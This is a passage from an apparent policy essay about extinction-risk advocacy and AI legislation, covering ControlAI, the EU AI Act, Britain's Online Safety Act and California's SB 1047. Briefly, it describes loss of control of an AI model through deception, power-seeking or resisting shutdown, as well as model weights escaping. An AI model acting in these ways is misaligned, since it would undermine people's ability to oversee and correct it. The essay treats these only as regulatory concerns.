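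ControlAI has been open about its fuller demands. On the forum LessWrong, where García Martínez's essay appeared under the username leticiagarcia (2025), García Martínez told readers that the group wanted a regulator with the power to license the training of large models and to prohibit superintelligence. García Martínez had also expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that their personal backgrounds, such as earlier work on regulation, mattered more than their party.

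The signatures are therefore weak evidence that British lawmakers would vote for a ban, but better evidence that advocates can win support for a moderate request while speaking frankly about extinction.

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 supporters was a lot. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, while Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, gained about 45. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, did better among MPs, winning 87 in about a year. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are MPs. But most of the public already wanted that referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days, whereas ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few members knew.

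The comparison is fair evidence that about three advisers recruited MPs unusually fast. It can't show that frankness was the reason, because none of the other eight campaigns was about AI. An equally persistent group that briefed MPs only on deepfakes might have signed up one in three of them, or two in three.

ControlAI has since taken the approach abroad. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in total by March 2026. In Canada and Germany, the number had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, with one staff member in each country. Ishual (2026), who leads the Canadian work, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* having briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers by late November. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly support a statement that the group released in June. If all of them were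 briefed first, that is about three in ten of those briefed, close to the early British rate. Andrea also says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

Results in the United States are harder to judge because ControlAI gives no number of public supporters there. It reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. According to lgonza, the group met 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices, in about nine months. ControlAI declines to support policies that do not deal with extinction, including moratoriums on data centers, so it has given up the alliances that the incremental strategy depends on.

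### A cooler reception in Washington

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Akash had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but many found the danger plausible, and some already worried about something like Skynet. However, staffers often responded with relief that somebody else was thinking about it, and did not plan to do anything themselves.

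About one in ten offices was considering taking a leading role in AI legislation. Akash counted roughly four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a great deal about extinction and could have helped advance a bill. Several people asked to see draft legislation, but Akash had none.

In meetings with congressional staffers, Akash mentioned superintelligence and loss of control as part of a longer list of dangers, and later wished to have emphasized them more. Other AI safety advocates in Washington had made speaking directly about these risks feel unwelcome, and one prominent figure had opposed the meetings altogether. Akash thought this culture had slowed policy work, but accepted that some advocates really would lose influence if they said everything they believed. So it is hard to know whether the staffers did little because Akash presented the risks mildly or because,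 as Akash also observed, Congress passes few bills on any subject.

The Center for AI Policy is a better test of openness because its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, said the group was explicitly telling policymakers that extinction risk was the reason for its proposals. It began work in June 2023, and less than two years later Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices. Many staffers had never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, or had never heard it made calmly.

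Green-Lowe reports that mentioning a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to bring "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When the group proposed compulsory audits, staffers were interested and invited it back to meet more senior colleagues. Under the proposal, private auditors would have examined the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office could have blocked a release if an audit did not satisfy it.

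The group says it was open about its motive, so the blank stares are poor evidence that staffers punish talk of extinction. The stares suggest that a staffer can listen to the warning and still think a ban is too far from anything Congress would pass. This also makes Green-Lowe's experience easier to reconcile with ControlAI's, because the binding regulation sought in the British statement is closer to his audits than to a ban. But Green-Lowe was explaining to donors why his group did not campaign for a pause, which gave him a reason to stress how poorly staffers received the idea.

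Green-Lowe's group also held panels on more familiar topics, such as AI and music, education or national security, mainly to meet staffers who would not otherwise have known about the group. He found that when people looked closely at any part of the subject, they usually came to some of the more threatening risks.

The center's 406 meetings gave it good access, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to their AI bills. Some of these edits would have strengthened a safety office's powers or protected its officials' financial independence. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an exceptionally unproductive Congress. He hoped that the staffers the center had come to know would ask for its advice after a frightening AI incident, but the center ran out of money and closed.

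Washington may have become more receptive since then. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant in PauseAI's lobbying describes asking for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI. They found the meetings hard to evaluate but encouraging overall, and the staffers asked useful questions.

### Experts who hold back

Soares believes advocates underestimate what officials are ready to hear. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that their worries were "much bigger than that". The official feared AI would improve itself until it became superintelligent and wiped out humanity, and thought this could begin in as little as three years.

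If the story is accurate, the guests misjudged at least one politician. But Soares is not free to give the details, so nobody else can check it. People have suggested to him that officials say such things to please supporters, and a politician at dinner with people who fear AI has an obvious reason to agree with them.

Even public remarks can be hard to interpret. Senator Ted Cruz once asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Some of Soares's friends took Cruz's dismissive tone as a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that the senator had started to think about the danger. Advocates who report on private meetings have to make the same kind of judgment, and readers see only their interpretation.

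At a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", called that effect his own biggest nightmare, and asked whether Altman shared the concern. The full transcript is published as *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

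Altman replied at length about jobs, saying he expected AI to eliminate some and create better ones. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as a tool that people controlled. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would do "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not use the word "extinction" in that answer, although he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement later the same month.

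The exchange supports Soares's complaint that vague experts leave lawmakers with the wrong idea. Blumenthal gave Altman an easy chance to explain what he had meant, and Altman didn't take it. But the exchange also suggests that plain words may not be enough. Altman's original sentence was very blunt, and Blumenthal, who had it in front of him, still connected it to something more familiar. García Martínez's slow approach, which begins with who is worried and then explains why, seems designed for listeners like Blumenthal.

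Six months later, Malo Bourgon, chief executive of Soares's institute, submitted a written statement to a private forum that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues had organized. In the statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) wrote that human extinction was the most likely result of building AI smarter than people before solving the problem of controlling it. He also mentioned a present harm, the threat that image generators posed to his wife's graphic design business, but he did not present it as the main issue.

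Along with this warning, Bourgon suggested that Congress could start by requiring companies to test for dangerous abilities and report the results, and by setting up a registry of advanced chips. He pointed out that the mildest version of the testing rule, which would only require companies to report any tests they chose to run, would give them a reason not to test. Later, an international coalition would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

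The senators had chosen to hear this, since the session's title included "Doomsday Scenarios". Bourgon's statement does not record how they responded. Green-Lowe later complained that Congress's two main reports on AI used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes that dismissed existential risk. Bourgon's candor had little visible effect on those reports, but many things shape a congressional report, so this does not show that it hurt his cause.

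### From a meeting to a vote

Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more curious about AI, or less busy, than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI's rate of about one in two can't be applied to a whole parliament. Its 125 supporters made up about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians. Sending more emails may reduce this bias, since some people who answer the fifth had just been busy, but the members most hostile to regulation may never answer.

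Courtesy makes it hard to tell what the lawmakers and staff who do meet with advocates think. Green-Lowe admits that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior congressional staff, because humoring them is easier than offending them. He and Akash both looked for signs of interest that required more commitment, such as introductions to colleagues or a request for comments on a draft bill. Even these are difficult for outsiders to verify. Green-Lowe would not name the offices that accepted his edits, because doing so would breach Washington's norms, and staffers seldom publish their side of these meetings. An aide who found a visitor alarmist or evasive has little reason to say so in public, so advocates' reports are least likely to include the reaction that the hidden-aim criticism predicts.

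A public signature is easier to check than a kind word and carries more political risk, but a vote carries more still. The staffers Akash described worried about extinction but left it to others. In Britain, some of ControlAI's supporters have gone further, holding two debates in the House of Lords and proposing an amendment on emergency shutdown powers. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

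ControlAI mostly briefed members without government jobs, while the AI industry concentrated on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or their allies, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

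## Whether laws on present harms have grown into wider ones

Three measures provide evidence on whether rules on present AI grow into stronger ones. The European Union's AI Act began with risky uses of AI and now also covers frontier models. Britain's Online Safety Act began with social media and search engines, and ministers are extending it to chatbots. A US executive order of October 2023 dealt with both present harms and very large training runs, and lasted less than fifteen months.

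### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the act in April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Other uses would have faced light duties or none. A system's risk level depended on the purpose its developer intended, but a large language model has no single purpose.

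The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit known for its work on extinction risk, says it pointed out this gap in a public consultation that August. Its account in Tech Policy Press, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, treats a draft from November 2021 as the first hint that general-purpose AI might need separate rules. That reading is generous, because the national governments represented in the Council had noticed the gap and responded with an exemption. Their draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), provided that general-purpose systems "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the act.

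EU member states partly reversed their position in 2022. In December, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed that a general-purpose system should meet some of the duties for high-risk systems if customers might use it for a high-risk purpose. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in June the European Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", the models on which products like ChatGPT run. According to the law firm CMS, further proposals, for "very capable foundation models", appeared during the final negotiations in December 2023.

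The finished law has a top tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which would take a chip performing a quadrillion operations a second over 300 years. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold, or add a model below it to the tier, without a new law, whereas SB 1047's $100 million figure was fixed.

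The EU AI Act is the clearest case of rules on present harms growing to cover catastrophic risk, but the growth happened before the law passed, when Parliament added foundation models to the draft. Advocates benefited from having a bill already under negotiation when ChatGPT arrived. Anyone hoping to repeat their success would need another bill open to amendment at the right moment, rather than a weak law already in place.

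### Open amendment or disguised aim

The legislators who widened the act said publicly what they wanted to add and roughly why. In April 2023, twelve Members of the European Parliament who were leading Parliament's work on the bill announced in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) that they were determined to add rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservatives. They cited the pause letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements".

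Opponents of the AI Act's rules for foundation models objected on grounds other than a hidden aim. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, largely because they feared that binding rules would hold back European companies. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* complains that lawmakers, under the influence of "apocalyptic scenarios", hastily added a new section to a nearly finished law instead of starting a careful separate process. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see unresolved questions about democratic legitimacy. These are reasonable complaints about a top tier that took shape late, in closed negotiations.

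The vague term "systemic risk" comes closer to a disguise. Someone worried about large-scale discrimination or about extinction could vote for it. In January 2024 CEPS was thankful that the act did not mention extinction and concluded that alarmism had not swayed EU regulators. The final act does not use the word, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions models that copy themselves and difficulties in keeping AI aligned with human intent.

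The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to explain how developers could comply, went further. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could result from deception, self-improvement or power-seeking, among other causes. Developers must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and may have to withhold a model that fails them. This goes beyond transparency, although each developer writes its own criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must comply in some other way.

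A reader who had welcomed the act for ignoring superintelligence might have felt misled by the code, but it would be hard to identify anyone who had misled them. The recital was public, about a thousand people and organizations took part in drafting the code, and one of the experts in charge was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### Delays to the original rules

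In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the act, and the EU adopted the changes on June 29, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The changes postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, including the duties on systemic risk, did not change, National Law Review reports. A technology lobby group complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission's proposal had missed the chance to raise the computing threshold. The European consumer organization BEUC called the proposal deregulation for the benefit of big technology companies.

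As a result, most of the act's original high-risk rules do not yet apply, while the rules on frontier models, which were added late, do. Campaigners on present harms have long feared being left behind in this way. Industry pressure and unfinished technical standards were among the causes of the delay, and there is no sign that the frontier rules caused it. The amendments also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

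The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Hugging Face incident had just become public, and Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the drafting of Parliament's version of the act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

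The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were getting harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) describes these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, along with an open letter asking European leaders to enforce the law in full. According to the letter, the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

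Supporters of small rules hope for this kind of disclosure, in which an official has the right to ask questions after an incident. Nobody can yet say whether the answers will lead to a stricter law. The letter mainly asks the EU to use its existing powers and hire people who can check the companies' claims.

### The Online Safety Act reaches chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act has grown since it passed. In 2017 a 14-year-old, Molly Russell, took her own life after viewing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father spoke publicly about her death in early 2019, and the government published plans for a law that April. The act became law in October 2023. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that it covers search engines and services on which users share content, and requires them to reduce illegal material and protect children. The communications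 regulator, Ofcom, enforces it.

The designers of the Online Safety Act wanted it to grow. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible in 2019, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that a list of dos and don'ts for companies would go out of date almost as soon as it was finished (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He therefore chose a duty of care, which requires companies to find and reduce the risks on their own services. Ofcom recommends particular measures in its codes of practice and can add to them without a new act. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) announced additions in November 2026, including the use of technology to detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse.

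A broad duty has not guaranteed that the regulator will enforce it broadly. Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped devise the duty of care, told the same committee that Ofcom had concentrated on takedown systems and age checks, which the act specifically mentioned. Nine months after the child-safety duties began, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content. Wright thought the harms might be multiplying as fast as the law dealt with them. Advocates who want a regulator to extend a child-safety law to more dangerous AI should probably expect it to do less than the wording allows.

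The Online Safety Act already applied to a chatbot that searched the internet or let users share its answers, but not to one that only generated replies for a single user. When peers tried to close this gap through the Crime and Policing Bill, the minister, Lord Hanson, said their amendments risked "duplicating and potentially undermining" the act, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records. When a scandal broke over Grok's fake sexual images, Ofcom could investigate the social network X, but not the standalone Grok service in the same way. In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to cover all chatbots, DW reported. By March 2 Hanson was himself proposing a power to do this, which is explained in Hanson and Levitt (2026), *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*.

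The power let ministers rewrite the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Parliament could accept or reject new rules but not amend them. Woods said in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) that this amounted to adding about another third to the act. Baroness Kidron, a longtime campaigner for children's safety online, wanted Parliament to write the duties into the bill itself.

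Peers agreed about the danger of chatbots but disliked the government's method. In the March 18 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called the power a "dangerous blank cheque" unless ministers gave four assurances. The Conservative Lord Davies accused the government of trying to "exploit a serious issue to centralise power", and warned that a later government could use the same power to remove all regulation of AI. This is a version of the hidden-aim criticism, though the aim he suspected was control by ministers, and he said he shared Kidron's objective. The bill became law on April 29, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Because the government has a large majority in the Commons, the bill's passage is weak evidence of how such a suspicion would affect a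 bill with less support.

Chatbots outside the act still have no new duties. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on which AI services to cover, and it plans to bring regulations to Parliament in 2027. The services under consideration include image and video generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Woods pointed out that the new power had to concern illegal activity because the Crime and Policing Bill dealt with crime. The regulations therefore can't cover emotional dependence on a chatbot that breaks no law.

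The act has therefore spread to more services and more technology without reaching loss of control. It comes closest to catastrophic risk through terrorism and weapons offenses, which are among its priority crimes. Regulations could require a chatbot's developer to reduce the chance that the chatbot helps a terrorist, and that might include help with a biological weapon. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records a promise in September 2026 by the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, of another law, which would make phones and tablets block nude images of children. The next debate in the Commons that afternoon was on superintelligence, but the government rejected a ban on it that same month.

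### An executive order that did not last

In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding document on discrimination, privacy and similar harms. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was much wider. It told federal agencies to act on biased AI in housing and hiring, privacy, and the labeling of AI-generated content. It also required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, to tell the government about the training, the model's security and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

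ChatGPT, the one-sentence statement on extinction and a set of voluntary promises from leading AI companies all appeared between the two documents. The order openly listed extreme risks, including biological weapons and models that evade human control, among the dangers it was meant to address. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, for its authority to demand reports.

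President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never put the reporting duty into a statute, so he could end it without Congress's approval. The EU's systemic-risk rules survived a period of deregulation partly because Parliament and the national governments would both have had to agree to change them.

Combining the two subjects may also have hurt the order's chances of surviving. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That complaint fits the sections on discrimination better than the duty to report training runs, to which OpenAI and Anthropic had raised no basic objection. A separate order on reporting might have had a better chance, but Republicans had also attacked the use of the Defense Production Act, and Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders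 on the same day as this one, so a separate order could easily have been revoked too.

The government's AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up at the time of the order, kept testing models under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff and experience outlasted the legal duty to report, as supporters of building up agencies would hope, but it could no longer count on receiving the reports.

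### Whether the earlier law caused the later one

A legislature that has passed a weak law may later pass a strong one because the weak law helped, or because voters there were worried about AI all along. In the invented example below, the weak law has no effect on whether a strong one passes. Of 200 legislatures, 100 have worried voters. Each of these has an 80% chance of passing a weak law and a 40% chance of later passing a strong one. Each of the other 100 has a 20% chance of passing the weak law and a 5% chance of later passing the strong one.

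| Public concern | Passed the weak law | Of these, later passed the strong law | Did not pass the weak law | Of these, later passed the strong law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Low | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 100 | 12 |

Whether or not they have the weak law, 40% of worried legislatures and 5% of the rest pass the strong one. Legislatures with the weak law are still almost three times as likely overall to pass the strong one, 33% against 12%, because a larger share of them are worried. An advocate who saw only the totals might mistake this for evidence that small steps work.

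Rules on AI seem to multiply as the technology spreads, so some of the growth that advocates credit to an earlier law would probably have happened without it. ChatGPT alarmed legislators in many countries, and the Grok scandal changed the British government's position within weeks. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, then deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, with little sign that campaigners worried about extinction were behind it.

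The EU and Britain both faced ChatGPT and the pause letter, and the British government took the risk of extinction seriously enough to host the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The EU already had an AI bill under negotiation and ended up with binding rules on frontier models. Britain had no such bill and still has no such rules, although Labour promised them. This is limited evidence that having a bill under negotiation makes such rules more likely. But the EU regulates technology more readily than Britain does, and might have written a separate law on frontier models if the AI Act hadn't been available.

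A better test would compare places where a weak law narrowly passed with places where a similar one narrowly failed, for reasons that had little to do with public opinion, such as an absent member or the end of a session. Utah's chatbot bill, which fell three votes short in the Senate, could be one of the failures. Researchers would first measure public concern and define what counts as a stronger law, then follow both groups for several years. They would have to include places where no stronger law followed, since people who write about this subject tend to start with laws that did expand.

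There are too few legislatures to give a clear answer soon on whether weak AI laws lead to stronger ones. If passing a weak law doubled the chance of a strong one from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 legislatures that passed a weak law and 200 that rejected one to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and there are only 50 US states. States also copy one another, so a law in California can affect whether a state that rejected a weak law later passes a strong one. Researchers could get more data by checking whether legislators in chambers that narrowly passed a weak bill later vote for stronger ones more often than legislators in chambers that narrowly rejected one.

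They could also look at what a later rule reused from the earlier one. The British plan for chatbots would reuse Ofcom, its duties and its fines, so the Online Safety Act has plainly made that extension easier, even if the Grok scandal prompted it. The EU's frontier rules reused much less of the original proposal. They needed a new definition, a new threshold and a new office in Brussels, because a system built around each product's intended use was little use for regulating general-purpose models.

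## California's SB 1047 and the narrower laws that followed

California's legislature tried to regulate frontier models directly in 2024 with SB 1047, which dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk. The EU's rules on these models, by contrast, grew out of a bill about other uses of AI. SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had published an outline in September 2023. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill. So did Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers.

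### What developers had to do

Wiener introduced the bill in the California Legislature in February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, as well as models of similar ability. Before training a covered model, developers would have to decide whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If so, they would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, they would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a detailed safety protocol. They could not start training while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", might use the capability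 to cause a disaster.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, no longer had this limit on training. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency would revise the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million would change only with inflation.

Developers still needed security, a way to shut the model down and a safety protocol before they began training. Before releasing a model, they had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

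SB 1047's most important duty was a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which Soares omits in summarizing the bill as more or less requiring annual safety reports. The ban goes well beyond transparency, even though each developer would have been the first to judge whether its own model was too dangerous to release.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill set no number for "mass casualties", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

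### How the amendments weakened enforcement

Under the February text, a developer that broke the law could owe up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations, even if nobody had been hurt. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener accepted amendments on August 15, including several that Anthropic had suggested. According to the co-sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the changes limited civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million. A developer that skipped its audit without causing such harm or risk would owe no penalty, although the final text still let the attorney general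 ask a court for an injunction.

The amendments also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury, which opponents had used to argue that the bill would put programmers in jail. They replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board inside an existing agency. They required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their protocols would work, as the February text had required. GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes a concession to startups under which a company would not be liable under the bill if it spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

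Legislators removed SB 1047's power to stop a training run and most of its penalties for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone, but they strengthened the bill in other places. The February text mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate", while the final text required them. Developers also had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with sensitive parts blacked out. A committee of the California Assembly proposed deleting an exemption that had spared some developers most of the duties.

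### How the bill described the danger

The February and August texts of SB 1047 describe the danger in the same words. After noting California's lead in AI and the technology's benefits, the legislature found that future AI, "if not properly subject to human controls", might be used to create new threats to public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. Neither text mentions extinction or existential risk.

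Wiener and the drafters chose to leave a warning about extinction out of the bill, against Soares's advice. Legislators later weakened the bill, as Soares says, but the warning was already absent when they received it.

The fear of losing control could still be seen in the definitions. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, and the "escape" of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A drafter worried only about terrorists using chatbots would have had little reason to include either clause.

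### Votes in Sacramento and letters from Washington

The bill passed easily, whatever legislators suspected about its backers' motives. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the Senate's May vote as 32 to 1, and the final August votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Senator Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. The difference may come from members changing or adding votes after the count.

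The best-documented opposition among elected officials came from members of Congress, who had no vote on the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that developers did not yet have standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also feared that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, because the original developer might be liable for what others did with them.

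Lofgren said the bill favored "hypothetical existential risks" over present harms. She connected it with existential risk despite its mild language, and she counted that against it. But she didn't complain that anyone had concealed the connection. She told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions, and she supported the bill's whistleblower protections and computing cluster.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They made much the same points and said it would do very little for public safety. The amendments came out at about the same time. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the changes had improved the bill, but not enough. They thought the government should deal with AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical materials and equipment needed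 to make them. They also preferred to leave the subject to Congress, although both had defended California's privacy laws against federal preemption.

In their letter, Lofgren and Eshoo also raised a concern about regulatory capture. Supporters repeatedly said that only a few large companies would have to comply, and Lofgren and Eshoo replied that those companies might then influence the regulators to protect their own power. They described this as a possible effect of the law and did not suggest that Wiener or his co-sponsors intended it.

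Other prominent Democrats were equally polite. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said in a statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* that he appreciated the bill's intention but thought it would be ineffective and would punish small businesses. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. Courtesy between members of the same party is normal, and some of these politicians may have had unspoken suspicions. Still, they didn't allege bad faith, though the charge would have been useful to people trying to defeat the bill.

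### Newsom's veto

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He worried about harming California's AI industry, which included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

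Newsom did not mention extinction or question anyone's motives. His remark about false security resembles Soares's complaint that the bill implied safety reports could deal with the problem, but Newsom was talking about which models the bill covered.

Supporters of the bill doubted that these were his real reasons. Few people had asked for stricter rules on small models, and the bill's opponents had mostly demanded assurances that it would not cover them. The law he signed in 2025 gives this doubt some support, because it also focuses on the most powerful models.

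When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. Supporters of the incremental strategy hope that such laws will make legislators more willing to address catastrophic risk, but Newsom used them to show that he was already acting. The laws made the veto easier to defend, though he might well have vetoed the bill without them.

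### The charge of doomsday thinking

Industry groups were harsher than the members of Congress. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) that California was legislating on "science fiction fantasies" and that the bill had more in common with *The Terminator* than the real world. A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), another trade group, called the harms entirely theoretical and objected to regulating how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), one of the bill's fiercest opponents, acknowledged in a letter to Wiener that he meant to protect Californians but argued that the bill would hold back innovation.

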